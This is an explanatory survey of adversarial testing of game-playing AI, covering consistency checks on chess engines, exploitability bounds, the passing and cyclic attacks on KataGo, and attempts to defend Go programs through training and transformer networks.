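Three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed about the rest after longer thought and discussion. They also recognised the program's new move as a losing mistake in every case where it had played without search, but in only 70% of cases where it had used search, because search had already removed the most obvious blunders.

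The players saw the original board and move next to the new ones. The check therefore shows that amateurs can recognise the mistakes once someone points them out, but not that they would have found the right move themselves. A stricter test would show them the altered board without the original, among other positions that the program had played correctly.

A program can also serve as the verifier, even if it is much weaker than the agent. Lan and colleagues tested an AlphaZero-style agent on NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal. Their verifier was a conventional search program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the agent. In 10 of 20 self-play games, they found an altered position in which the agent's network chose a bad move and the verifier identified it as bad.

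### Is a strange history a fair test?

Go networks usually receive the most recent moves as well as the current board. Wang and colleagues object that the added stones give KataGo an unrealistic history, in which it seems to have just played a bad move. They add that an attacker who could force an opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

This is a good reason not to treat the success rates as a measure of how often KataGo would lose. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found, which opponents trained to win whole games have to do. The objection matters less if the aim is to test KataGo's judgement, because the altered positions are legal and a human who took over at that point could ignore the useless stones.

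The history explains some of the failures. In the example above, KataGo's network chooses E1 without any search if the history lists White's earlier move at E3 last. The researchers tried to reduce this dependence by averaging the network's policy over two orderings of the recent moves. This lowered the success rate of the one-stone policy attack from 84% to 58%, and that of the two-stone attack from 100% to 89%. Half of the averaged policy still came from the unusual history, so the remaining failures may come from the history, the board or both. Hiding the history from the network would be a cleaner test.

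### Contradictions as evidence

An examiner of this kind can share the blind spots of the agent it examines, particularly if both use the same network. Checking an agent's answers for contradictions avoids the need for an examiner. Fluri and colleagues describe the general method, called a consistency check, as a rule about related inputs:

$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\;\Rightarrow\;Q(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots)$$

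P is a relation between inputs that a person can verify, such as one board being a rotation of the other. Q is a relation that must hold between the correct outputs whenever P holds, such as the two evaluations being equal. If P holds but Q does not, the program f is wrong on at least one of the inputs.

Besides rotating boards and swapping the players' set-ups, researchers tested Leela Chess Zero with two checks that compare its evaluations before and after a move. When a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who is winning, so the two evaluations should match once the sign is reversed for the other player. The evaluation should also barely change after the move Leela recommends, since Leela considers that move the best available.

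Each check used 400,000 positions from master games. With 400 search nodes, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 after 6.3% of forced moves and 19.5% of recommended moves. It changed by more than 0.5 after about 0.01% of forced moves and 0.03% of recommended moves, or roughly 40 and 120 positions.

The small changes are weak evidence of error, partly because Fluri and colleagues used Leela's mean value for the best move as the evaluation of a position. Before a forced move, this mean covers everything the search tried afterwards, including poor replies. After the forced move, it covers only the best reply. Suppose the best reply has 300 visits and a mean of 0.5, and the other replies have 100 visits and a mean of 0.1, all from the same player's point of view. The evaluation is 0.4 before the forced move and 0.5 after it, although both come from the same search results. They also expect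 a small change after each recommended move, because the outcome becomes less uncertain as the game goes on, but neither effect can easily produce a change of 0.5.

Some of the large changes reflect real blunders. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move lets White force mate.

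More search reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them. With a single node, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2% of recommended moves. This fell to 0.2% with 400 nodes and 0.03% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on how large a change counted as a failure.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so the researchers also used a genetic algorithm. It started with random boards, kept those whose evaluations changed most when rotated, and altered and recombined them over 20 generations. With 1,600 nodes, rotation changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it generated, compared with 0.05% of random positions. Because the algorithm builds new boards from earlier failures, many of these positions are probably variations on the same few mistakes.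 The higher rate shows that the genetic algorithm works, but it is poor evidence of how common such mistakes are.

### Which of the two evaluations is wrong?

The rook move was an easy case, because the forced mate shows that the first evaluation was wrong. Usually there is no such evidence. Suppose an agent evaluates a pawnless position, with no castling possible, at 0.6 and its rotated copy at −0.1. The positions are equivalent, so they have the same true value. These are the errors for each possible result under best play:

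| True value | Error of 0.6 | Error of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Win (1) | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Draw (0) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Loss (−1) | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The second evaluation is worse if the position is a win, and the first is worse if it is a draw or a loss. Whatever the true value, the two errors add up to at least 0.7, the distance between the evaluations, so at least one error is 0.35 or more. A tester can report this minimum without knowing anything else about the position.

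The real error may be far larger than the minimum revealed by the contradiction. For example, if the position is a loss, the evaluations are wrong by 1.6 and 0.9, and the minimum is only a fraction of that.

### A fault in the program or a side effect of search?

Software engineers used this kind of test long before anyone applied it to chess engines. They call it *metamorphic testing* because the tester transforms an input and observes how the output changes. Segura, Fraser and colleagues date the idea to 1998 in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*.

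In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) applied metamorphic testing to Stockfish 15 with more than 40,000 positions. They reflected boards, swapped the players' set-ups, replaced pieces with better ones and played the engine's recommended moves. Stockfish broke every one of the tests' rules at least some of the time, and they concluded that the method can identify faults in the engine.

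Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and got similar results, but they interpret them differently. The original test let Stockfish look only ten plies ahead (a ply is one player's turn), and many of its positions were random boards or puzzles. On 21,000 positions from Lichess games, with a depth of 20, reflecting the board almost never changed the evaluation by more than 30 centipawns. Both the new positions and the greater depth were necessary for this result. On the original mix of positions, greater depth did not help, and contradictions between swapped set-ups became more common.

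They also traced the differences to the order in which Stockfish tries moves. Stockfish saves time by skipping lines that cannot improve on what it has already found, so this order affects which lines it examines. Transforming the board changes the order. When the researchers made Stockfish use matching orders for a board and its colour-swapped version, 95% of the differences on random positions and 64% of those on Lichess positions disappeared at depth 10. At depth 20, the same change removed only 10% and 5% respectively, although about half of the differences became very small.

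Martin and colleagues conclude that the contradictions result from how the search works, not from a bug. Stockfish's developers can reasonably accept that, since removing the contradictions would slow the engine down, but the cause matters little to someone relying on a single evaluation. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 at depth 20 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. After the researchers swapped the two sides, it should have given −0.66 but gave −2.17, a decisive advantage instead of a slight one. The disagreement disappeared again at greater depths, so a tester who tries only one depth may miss a contradiction or overestimate its importance.

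Stockfish also shows that equally strong programs can differ in reliability. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of it to play as well as Leela with 400 nodes. One evaluated positions with a neural network and searched about 81,000 nodes, while the other used an older hand-written evaluation and searched about 4.1 million. Swapping the two players' set-ups changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions for the neural version and 1.4% for the hand-written one. When the hand-written version also searched 81,000 nodes, it was about as inconsistent as the neural one on this check and much worse on rotated boards, so its advantage seems to have come from the larger search.

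### Consistent and still wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* later applied the same checks to six language models from late 2025, which had to evaluate chess positions from a text description of the board. Each model gave evaluations within 300 centipawns of each other for at most 10.6% of 500 rotated pairs. Many of the other answers wrongly called the rotated position illegal, often because the model saw a second king that was not there. The paper also shows that an average can hide such failures. One model's average difference on rotated boards covered only 32 of the 500 pairs, because the others included refusals or claims of a forced mate.

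Leaving rotation aside, ranking the six models by consistency gave the same order as ranking them by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two swapped places. Consistency may be a useful indicator of accuracy when no better measure is available. But it cannot replace a measure of accuracy, because a program that called every position a draw would pass all of these checks and be wrong about every position that is not drawn.

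A program can also become more consistent without correcting its mistakes. Averaging a network's evaluations of a board over all rotations and reflections guarantees the same result for each orientation, but if the network misjudges the position in every orientation, the average is wrong too. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo averages its policy over the board's symmetries by default and still loses to their adversary.

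## How badly can an opponent trained to beat the agent exploit it?

Altered boards and contradictory evaluations show that an agent misjudges some positions, but a real opponent would have to reach those positions through legal moves. Researchers test whether an opponent can do this by training a second program only to beat the agent. The agent's exploitability is the most that any such program could gain against it.

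### Exploitability in rock, paper, scissors

Let v be the value of a game under perfect play, and let u(π, br) be the average result of policy π against its best response, which is the opposing policy that does it the most damage. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) gives the usual definition of exploitability:

$$\text{expl}(\pi)=v-u(\pi,\text{br})$$

In rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. It would be 1 for a player who always chose rock, and 0 for one who chose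 each option a third of the time.

A tester who can't work out the best response can train an attacker by trial and error. An attacker that ends up playing paper half the time and rock otherwise earns 0.125. This proves that the exploitability is at least 0.125, but the true figure is 0.25. An attacker that settled on rock would earn nothing and make the player look perfect. A trained attacker therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and one that finds no weakness may just have trained badly.

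If an attacker in Go plays both colours equally often and wins a share w of its games, the agent's exploitability is at least 2w − 1, because the values of the two colours cancel out. The bound is zero at a win rate of 50%, which any agent can expect against a copy of itself. A win rate below 50% gives a negative bound, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

### Learning a best response to AlphaZero

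*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a general method. If the agent's policy stays fixed, the agent is part of the environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose optimal solution is a best response. The paper's attacker, ISMCTS-BR, trains much like AlphaZero. The main difference is that its search takes the agent's moves from the agent's own policy. In card games, it also uses that policy to estimate which hidden cards the agent holds.

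In small games, where the researchers could compute the largest possible gain exactly, ISMCTS-BR found at least 94.9% of it against policies close to equilibrium. In poker, a large game, it won 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet) against a reconstruction of the strong program Slumbot. An older, poker-specific method, which its designers had limited to checking and calling in the first two betting rounds, won about 4 big blinds per hand against the original program. The two tests differed in some details, but ISMCTS-BR probably missed most of what an opponent could win, so its bound can be loose in a large game.

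For Go, the researchers trained two AlphaZero agents, a standard one and a variant that learned its values differently. Both used 800 simulations per move. ISMCTS-BR won about 20% of its games against the standard agent and 40% against the variant. The researchers concluded that the standard agent was less exploitable, although it won only 23.25% of its games against the variant.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the results. Both of the attacker's win rates are below 50%, so neither gives a useful bound on exploitability. The variant is a much better attacker. It won 76.75% of its games against the standard agent, which puts that agent's exploitability at 0.53 or more. The experiment does show that this particular attacker beat the standard agent less often than it beat the variant.

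A curriculum made the attack much stronger. The attacker trained first against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then against 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published graph as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against 800 simulations, which is still a real exploit. AlphaZero is not public, so nobody outside DeepMind could check how strong this copy was. From indirect comparisons with other players, Wang and colleagues estimate that it was somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 humans and slightly better than the best human.

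### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose a harder target, KataGo. Its developer, David Wu, had already repaired several known weaknesses by hand. For example, KataGo's network receives the number of liberties of each group as an input, because Go networks sometimes miscount them.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights, and KataGo did not learn during the attack. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. Their training method, *victim-play*, replaces self-play with games between the adversary and the frozen victim. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, so that it learns to exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

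The adversary's search also differs from AlphaZero's. At its own turns it uses the normal selection formula, but at the victim's turns it samples a move from the victim's network. Suppose a move sets a trap that the victim can escape with only one reply. An ordinary search assumes a strong opponent, so with enough visits it values the move at close to −1. If the victim's network gives the saving reply a probability of only 2%, the adversary's search values the same move at

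$$0.98\times 1+0.02\times(-1)=0.96$$

This version of the search treats the victim as if it played without searching. A more accurate version runs a full search for the victim at each of its turns. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, each move would then take 600 × 4,096, or about 2.5 million, visits, so the main results use the simpler version.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo. So it trained first against early versions of KataGo, which are public, and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Its network is small, and evaluating it once takes about a fiftieth of the computation needed for KataGo's.

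### The passing exploit and the scoring dispute

The first adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where a human would consider most of them dead. KataGo, playing without search, then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, the standard scoring system for computer Go, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. The adversary therefore scored its corner, while KataGo scored nothing for a much larger area that still contained enemy stones.

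The adversary trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 1,047 of their 1,048 games. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After KataGo's last move before passing, its network predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was about to lose by 86.

Human players would score KataGo far ahead in these games, because they agree at the end on which stones are dead and take them off the board. Some observers therefore suspected that KataGo had learned to pass when a human would. In a LessWrong discussion of the attack, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one commenter pointed out that KataGo had trained on a modified version of the Tromp–Taylor rules that does not require a player to capture dead stones in its own territory.

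But Wang and colleagues scored their games with this modification, which removes dead stones only where the surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. KataGo's groups were not yet that secure, so the dead stones they surrounded stayed on the board. The researchers had also turned off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play. The network receives the rules as an input, and this version of the rules was at least as common in its training as any other. KataGo therefore lost under rules it had trained on, and its predictions were badly wrong.

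Still, the weakness is narrow. A program that played random moves near the edge of the board also won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, and all of its games against an older version. Both this program and the trained adversary did poorly when KataGo used more than a little search. The adversary with the more accurate model of its victim won 88% of its games against KataGo at 8 visits per move, but only 8% at 16 visits.

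In their 2022 workshop paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues first reported a win rate of over 80% against KataGo when it used enough search to be "near-superhuman". They later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of normal matches and got the much lower figures above.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers next changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. This patched version was almost as strong as the original, winning 45.6% of games against it. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, so the researchers trained a new one against it. Once the new adversary could beat the latest network playing without search, they raised the victim's search budget in steps to 131,072 visits, and this training produced the cyclic attack.

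A Go expert on the team analysed one game in detail. KataGo had 1,600 visits per move and estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started a small group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined up into a ring. From move 74 onwards, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189, and the expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save the ring, and it lost the game.

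The adversary captures the ring, so the result does not depend on how anyone scores dead stones. On the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, its sample wins against KataGo with 10 million visits are by 89.5 to 167.5 points. The sample losses are also large, at 127.5 and 282.5 points, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap.

These are the adversary's win rates with 600 visits per move, with exact 95% intervals:

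| KataGo version | KataGo's visits | Games | Adversary's wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Original | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

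The patch created a new weakness in KataGo. Another adversary learned to beat the patched version by setting up positions where the right move is to pass. The cyclic adversary does just as well against the unpatched version, so it must be exploiting a different weakness.

With 10 million visits, KataGo searches almost 17,000 times as much as the adversary and needs more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, yet the adversary still won 72% of the games. It had won 82% when KataGo used fewer visits, but the drop could be chance, because each figure comes from only 50 games. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads at once in the test with more visits, compared with 10 in the other, and more threads tend to make it slightly weaker for a given number of visits.

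These figures probably understate how exploitable KataGo is. KataGo won nine of the 50 games it played with 1 million visits, but in five of those the adversary made a mistake in a winning position. When the researchers gave the adversary the more accurate model of its victim in those five positions, it found the right move each time, though in one case it had to simulate 100,000 visits for each of KataGo's replies. If it had won all five games, it would have won 92% of the 50.

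Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Much of this went to running the victim's searches. The adversary played only about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. A research group could afford this much computing, but most hobbyists could not.

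The adversary's progress during training also shows why failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. After 220 million training steps, it consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. It struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, and the final version was trained for 545 million. A tester who stopped at 400 million steps would have concluded that ordinary amounts of search protect KataGo.

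### Almost certain of winning until the capture

For most of a typical game that the adversary wins, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before KataGo loses the ring. In some games, the estimate swings back and forth first. The adversary's predictions change much more gradually.

KataGo's estimates don't reveal the danger in these games because they show the games as already won. A program set to search longer whenever a position looks close would therefore rarely use the extra search in them.

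David Wu suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone but cannot detect when that information has gone all the way round a ring. This would make it count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety. Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea with pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but both had the same best move and the same player in the lead. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

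The researchers also found a few parts of the network, in its 26th layer, that responded very differently to the two positions. When they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, those parts did not show this difference. These tests are good evidence that the ring itself causes the network to misjudge the position, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice. The adversary's results on smaller boards fit the same explanation, since it forms rings only on boards of 12×12 or larger and wins only on those boards.

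### Other programs and a human attacker

The same adversary, with no further training, won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs searched enough to be stronger than any human. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, which its opponents often didn't play. The low win rates are therefore weak evidence of how exploitable the two programs are, but the wins show that KataGo isn't the only program with the weakness.

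A human attacker was more adaptable. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. The hardest part was capturing the ring before the program defended, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which ran a version of KataGo and was the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

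This win rate comes from only fifteen games, so its 95% interval is wide, from 68% to nearly 100%. But other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. An attacker may therefore not need access to a closed program to beat it, because they can learn the strategy on an open-source program and reuse it.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023) still calls these programs superhuman. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* disputes the label because strong human players can beat them. The disagreement is largely about what "superhuman" means. KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games but not in the worst case. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the years before their attack, although many professionals used the program.

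### What the adversary's losses to amateurs show

The cyclic adversary loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats, so its wins over KataGo must come from weaknesses that novices don't share, rather than from greater overall skill at Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. In a month of public play on KGS, it played more than 2,300 games and was ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

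The adversary still predicted KataGo's moves when it played humans, so its search modelled the wrong opponent. This may have weakened its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, because their adversaries do not even transfer well between versions of KataGo. The passing adversary eventually won almost every game against the latest version without search, but only about 22% against an earlier, weaker version, which a generally strong player would have found easier to beat.

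### Searching for many failures instead of one

Once an adversary can win with one exploit, training gives it little incentive to find another. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the cyclic attack emerged only after the passing exploit had been blocked, and that later training against a better-defended KataGo produced an unrelated "gift attack".

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes MADRID, a method designed to collect different failures. The paper tests it on TiZero, an agent that plays a football video game. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and stores a separate starting situation in each cell for each of several reference policies. It repeatedly makes small changes to these situations, estimates how much worse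 TiZero does than the reference policy in each, and replaces the stored situation if the new one has a larger gap. This produces a map of failures across the pitch, including some that involve the offside rule.

MADRID searches over situations instead of training an opponent, so it doesn't show that a real opponent could create those situations. The same limit applies to a Go position that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Black has several separate groups and can always win by connecting two of them whenever White threatens to cut them apart. This is easy for a human, but when KataGo plays itself from this position, it loses 40% of games as Black.

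So far, the strong evidence that an opponent can steer an agent into positions it misplays comes from Go. Timbers and colleagues also trained attackers for chess and Connect Four, but only against opponents that moved at random. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest attacking strong programs in other games. Comparable attacks on strong chess engines are hard to find, even in recent work. *Search-contempt* (2025), for example, proposes a new search method for AlphaZero-style programs and suggests that the method's similarity to adversarial training could make them less prone to attack. The benefits it measures are gains in playing strength of up to 70 Elo points in ordinary chess and about 150 in odds chess, where one side starts without a piece. The exploitability of engines like Leela Chess Zero will remain unknown until someone trains a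 serious adversary against one.

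## Can training or a new architecture remove the weaknesses found in Go programs?

A human novice can learn to defend against the cyclic attack from a short explanation, but Go programs have been harder to protect. KataGo's developer, David Wu, and several researchers have tried three defences: training on positions that contain rings, nine rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Each defended program beat the older attackers in nearly every game but lost many games to attackers trained afterwards.

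### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues, who tested all three defences, precisely define three requirements for a robust Go agent. A Go program is *human-robust* if it never loses a game that an ordinary player could have saved. They imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. If that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally turn the loss into a win, the program is not human-robust. Because the observer chooses which moves to hand over, the person doesn't have to be better than the program in general. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as some beginners' rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but may accidentally spoil a trap.

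*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program π, it is

$$C_p(\pi)=\min_a\{\text{cost}(a): a\text{ beats }\pi\text{ in at least a share }1-p\text{ of games}\}$$

where cost(a) is the computation needed to train attacker a, and the attacker may use no more computation per move than π does. At p = 0.1, for example, this is the cost of the cheapest attacker that wins 90% of its games. Experiments give only an upper limit, since someone may later find a cheaper attack. One limit needs no experiment. Anyone who repeats the program's own training gets an equally strong opponent, so winning half the games never has to cost more than the program did.

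*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a program starts beating an attacker as its own search budget grows. The researchers compare this with how quickly the program starts beating a copy of itself that always uses 512 visits. If beating the attacker takes more search than beating the copy, search is not correcting the weakness efficiently.

None of the defended programs is human-robust. In the cyclic attacks, the victim can save its ring by capturing the small group inside it in time, which an amateur can almost always do.

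### Training on hand-made ring positions

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that already contained a ring. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more kinds of ring. Wu had already used hand-made positions to improve KataGo's play in the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern that Go programs tend to misplay.

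The new positions had a clear effect. In a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu reported a "dramatic shift" in the network's predictions for many ring positions within two months. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original cyclic adversary. The defence also took little computing. KataGo's training over that year took about 10,400 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). If games with rings took about as much computing as other games, they accounted for only tens of GPU-days.

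But the researchers resumed training the original adversary against the updated networks, and it then won 47% of its games against a May 2023 network that used 4,096 visits, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on their website. Tseng and colleagues later trained it further against newer networks. The resulting attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. The attacker built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that still worked.

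They also found an attack that does not involve rings. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 it needs for superhuman play. In Go, a group is safe if it has two eyes, which are separate empty spaces that it surrounds. The adversary leaves a group with too few eyes inside KataGo's territory, where it should die. KataGo then makes a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. The rules forbid KataGo from taking one stone back right away, because this would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary uses the delay to complete its second eye, which saves the group. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

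In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, neither attacker was a serious threat to the latest network. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to train another cyclic attacker, which builds a larger ring. This attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten earlier programs by hand, also learned these attacks. *Positional adversarial training* describes his games against the December 2023 network. Using the attack with the fixed inner shape, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. The large ring was much easier, and he beat the network at 4,096 visits after two failures. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo played without search. In several attempts at 256 and 512 visits, he set up the right positions but KataGo did not offer the gift.

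### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on three board layouts instead of one had helped AlphaZero cope with new layouts in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe. Tseng and colleagues hoped that a greater variety of attacks would do something similar for KataGo. They started with the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. The victim trains until its results against the latest attacker stop improving. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself, so that it doesn't forget how to play ordinary Go.
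2. The attacker trains against a frozen copy of the new victim.

This method needs no hand-made positions, and a much larger share of the training games involve an attack. Each new victim quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the victims rarely reached 100%, and they remained vulnerable at very low visit counts. The defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the ninth-round victim in 66% of games, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

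The ninth-round attacker, which no victim had trained against, beat the ninth-round victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All the attackers in the series built rings, but the groups inside varied from very large to small, and the last attacker's was a minimal diamond shape. A human who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but the victims had to learn each variation more or less separately.

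The researchers also trained two attackers that had never played the victims from earlier rounds. One won 81% of its games against the ninth-round victim at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. It gets the victim to build a ring that includes "bamboo joints". A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them, and it is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays at one point, the owner can connect at the other. When the attacker threatens to split a joint, the victim defends it. This fills the ring's last liberty, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

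The other attacker passes on its first few moves before it builds a ring. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. When it plays Black, it depends on a KataGo setting that stops the victim from passing in reply. If the victim could pass, the game would end at once and White would win.

### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all have the cyclic weakness, and all use convolutional networks. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so these networks may have trouble recognising a ring that stretches across the board. A *vision transformer* divides the board into small patches, here 2×2 points, and every patch can exchange information with every other patch in each layer.

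Tseng and colleagues replaced the main part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best human professionals with 32,768 visits. They report that, with 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after going wrong in the flying dagger opening. Its training had not included KataGo's hand-made positions for that opening.

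The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that it should not win any games against a program of this strength. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also used a cyclic attack to beat the transformer at 65,536 visits.

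As a control, the researchers trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The attacker trained against the transformer also beat this network easily, so its attack does not depend on the type of network. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and neither showed signs of recovering as it grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength, which is weak evidence that transformers resist the attack slightly better.

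A mixture of the two designs may do better still. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. They played 30 games from each of 24 openings in which the original cyclic adversary had already set up a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%.

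Ju and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted the final owner of the stones in the ring, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A network that always predicted 0 would have an error of 1, so the mixed network was much less often confidently wrong but still did not reliably predict that the ring would be lost. They used only the old adversary and did not train a new one against their network.

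### Old attackers and fresh ones

That omission matters, because an attacker trained against the defended program can do far better than an old one. Tseng and colleagues' results show the difference for all three defences:

| Defended program | Old attacker's wins | Fresh attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| Ninth-round victim | about 3% at 300 visits | 91% at 512 visits |
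| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The first row gives the clearest comparison because both tests use the same network and search budget. Most of the weakness remained, even though the old attacker's win rate fell from 65% against the December 2023 network to 3%.

A test against any single attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the defender has trained on that attacker's games, a low win rate for the attacker shows that the defender has learned to stop that attack, and perhaps some close variants, but not how many other attacks remain. A real attacker can adapt as the researchers did, especially when the program is free to download.

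Testing with a newly trained attacker can still overstate a victim's robustness, because the attacker's training may fail. Against the ninth-round victim at 4,096 visits, the two attackers that had not met earlier victims won only 4% and 5% of games. Those results alone would have suggested that search makes the victim safe, but the ninth-round attacker won 59% at the same budget. The victims from rounds five, six and eight also seemed unusually robust, because the attackers trained against them did badly. But those attackers had trained only against victims with up to 32 visits, and the ninth-round attacker later beat all three victims even at high visit counts.

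An attacker's training can also stall for reasons that have little to do with the victim's strength. While learning the gift attack, the adversary began dragging games out to the move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. At one point, 59% of its games ended this way. The adversary stopped only after the researchers penalized reaching the limit more heavily than an ordinary loss.

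### The price of an attack

The defences did make strong attacks more expensive. These are the most successful attackers that Tseng and colleagues report against each version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. The costs include the training of any earlier attackers they started from:

| Version of KataGo | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, GPU-days | Share of victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
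| December 2023 | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 3,671 | 9% |
| Ninth-round victim | 59% | 7,337 | 26% |

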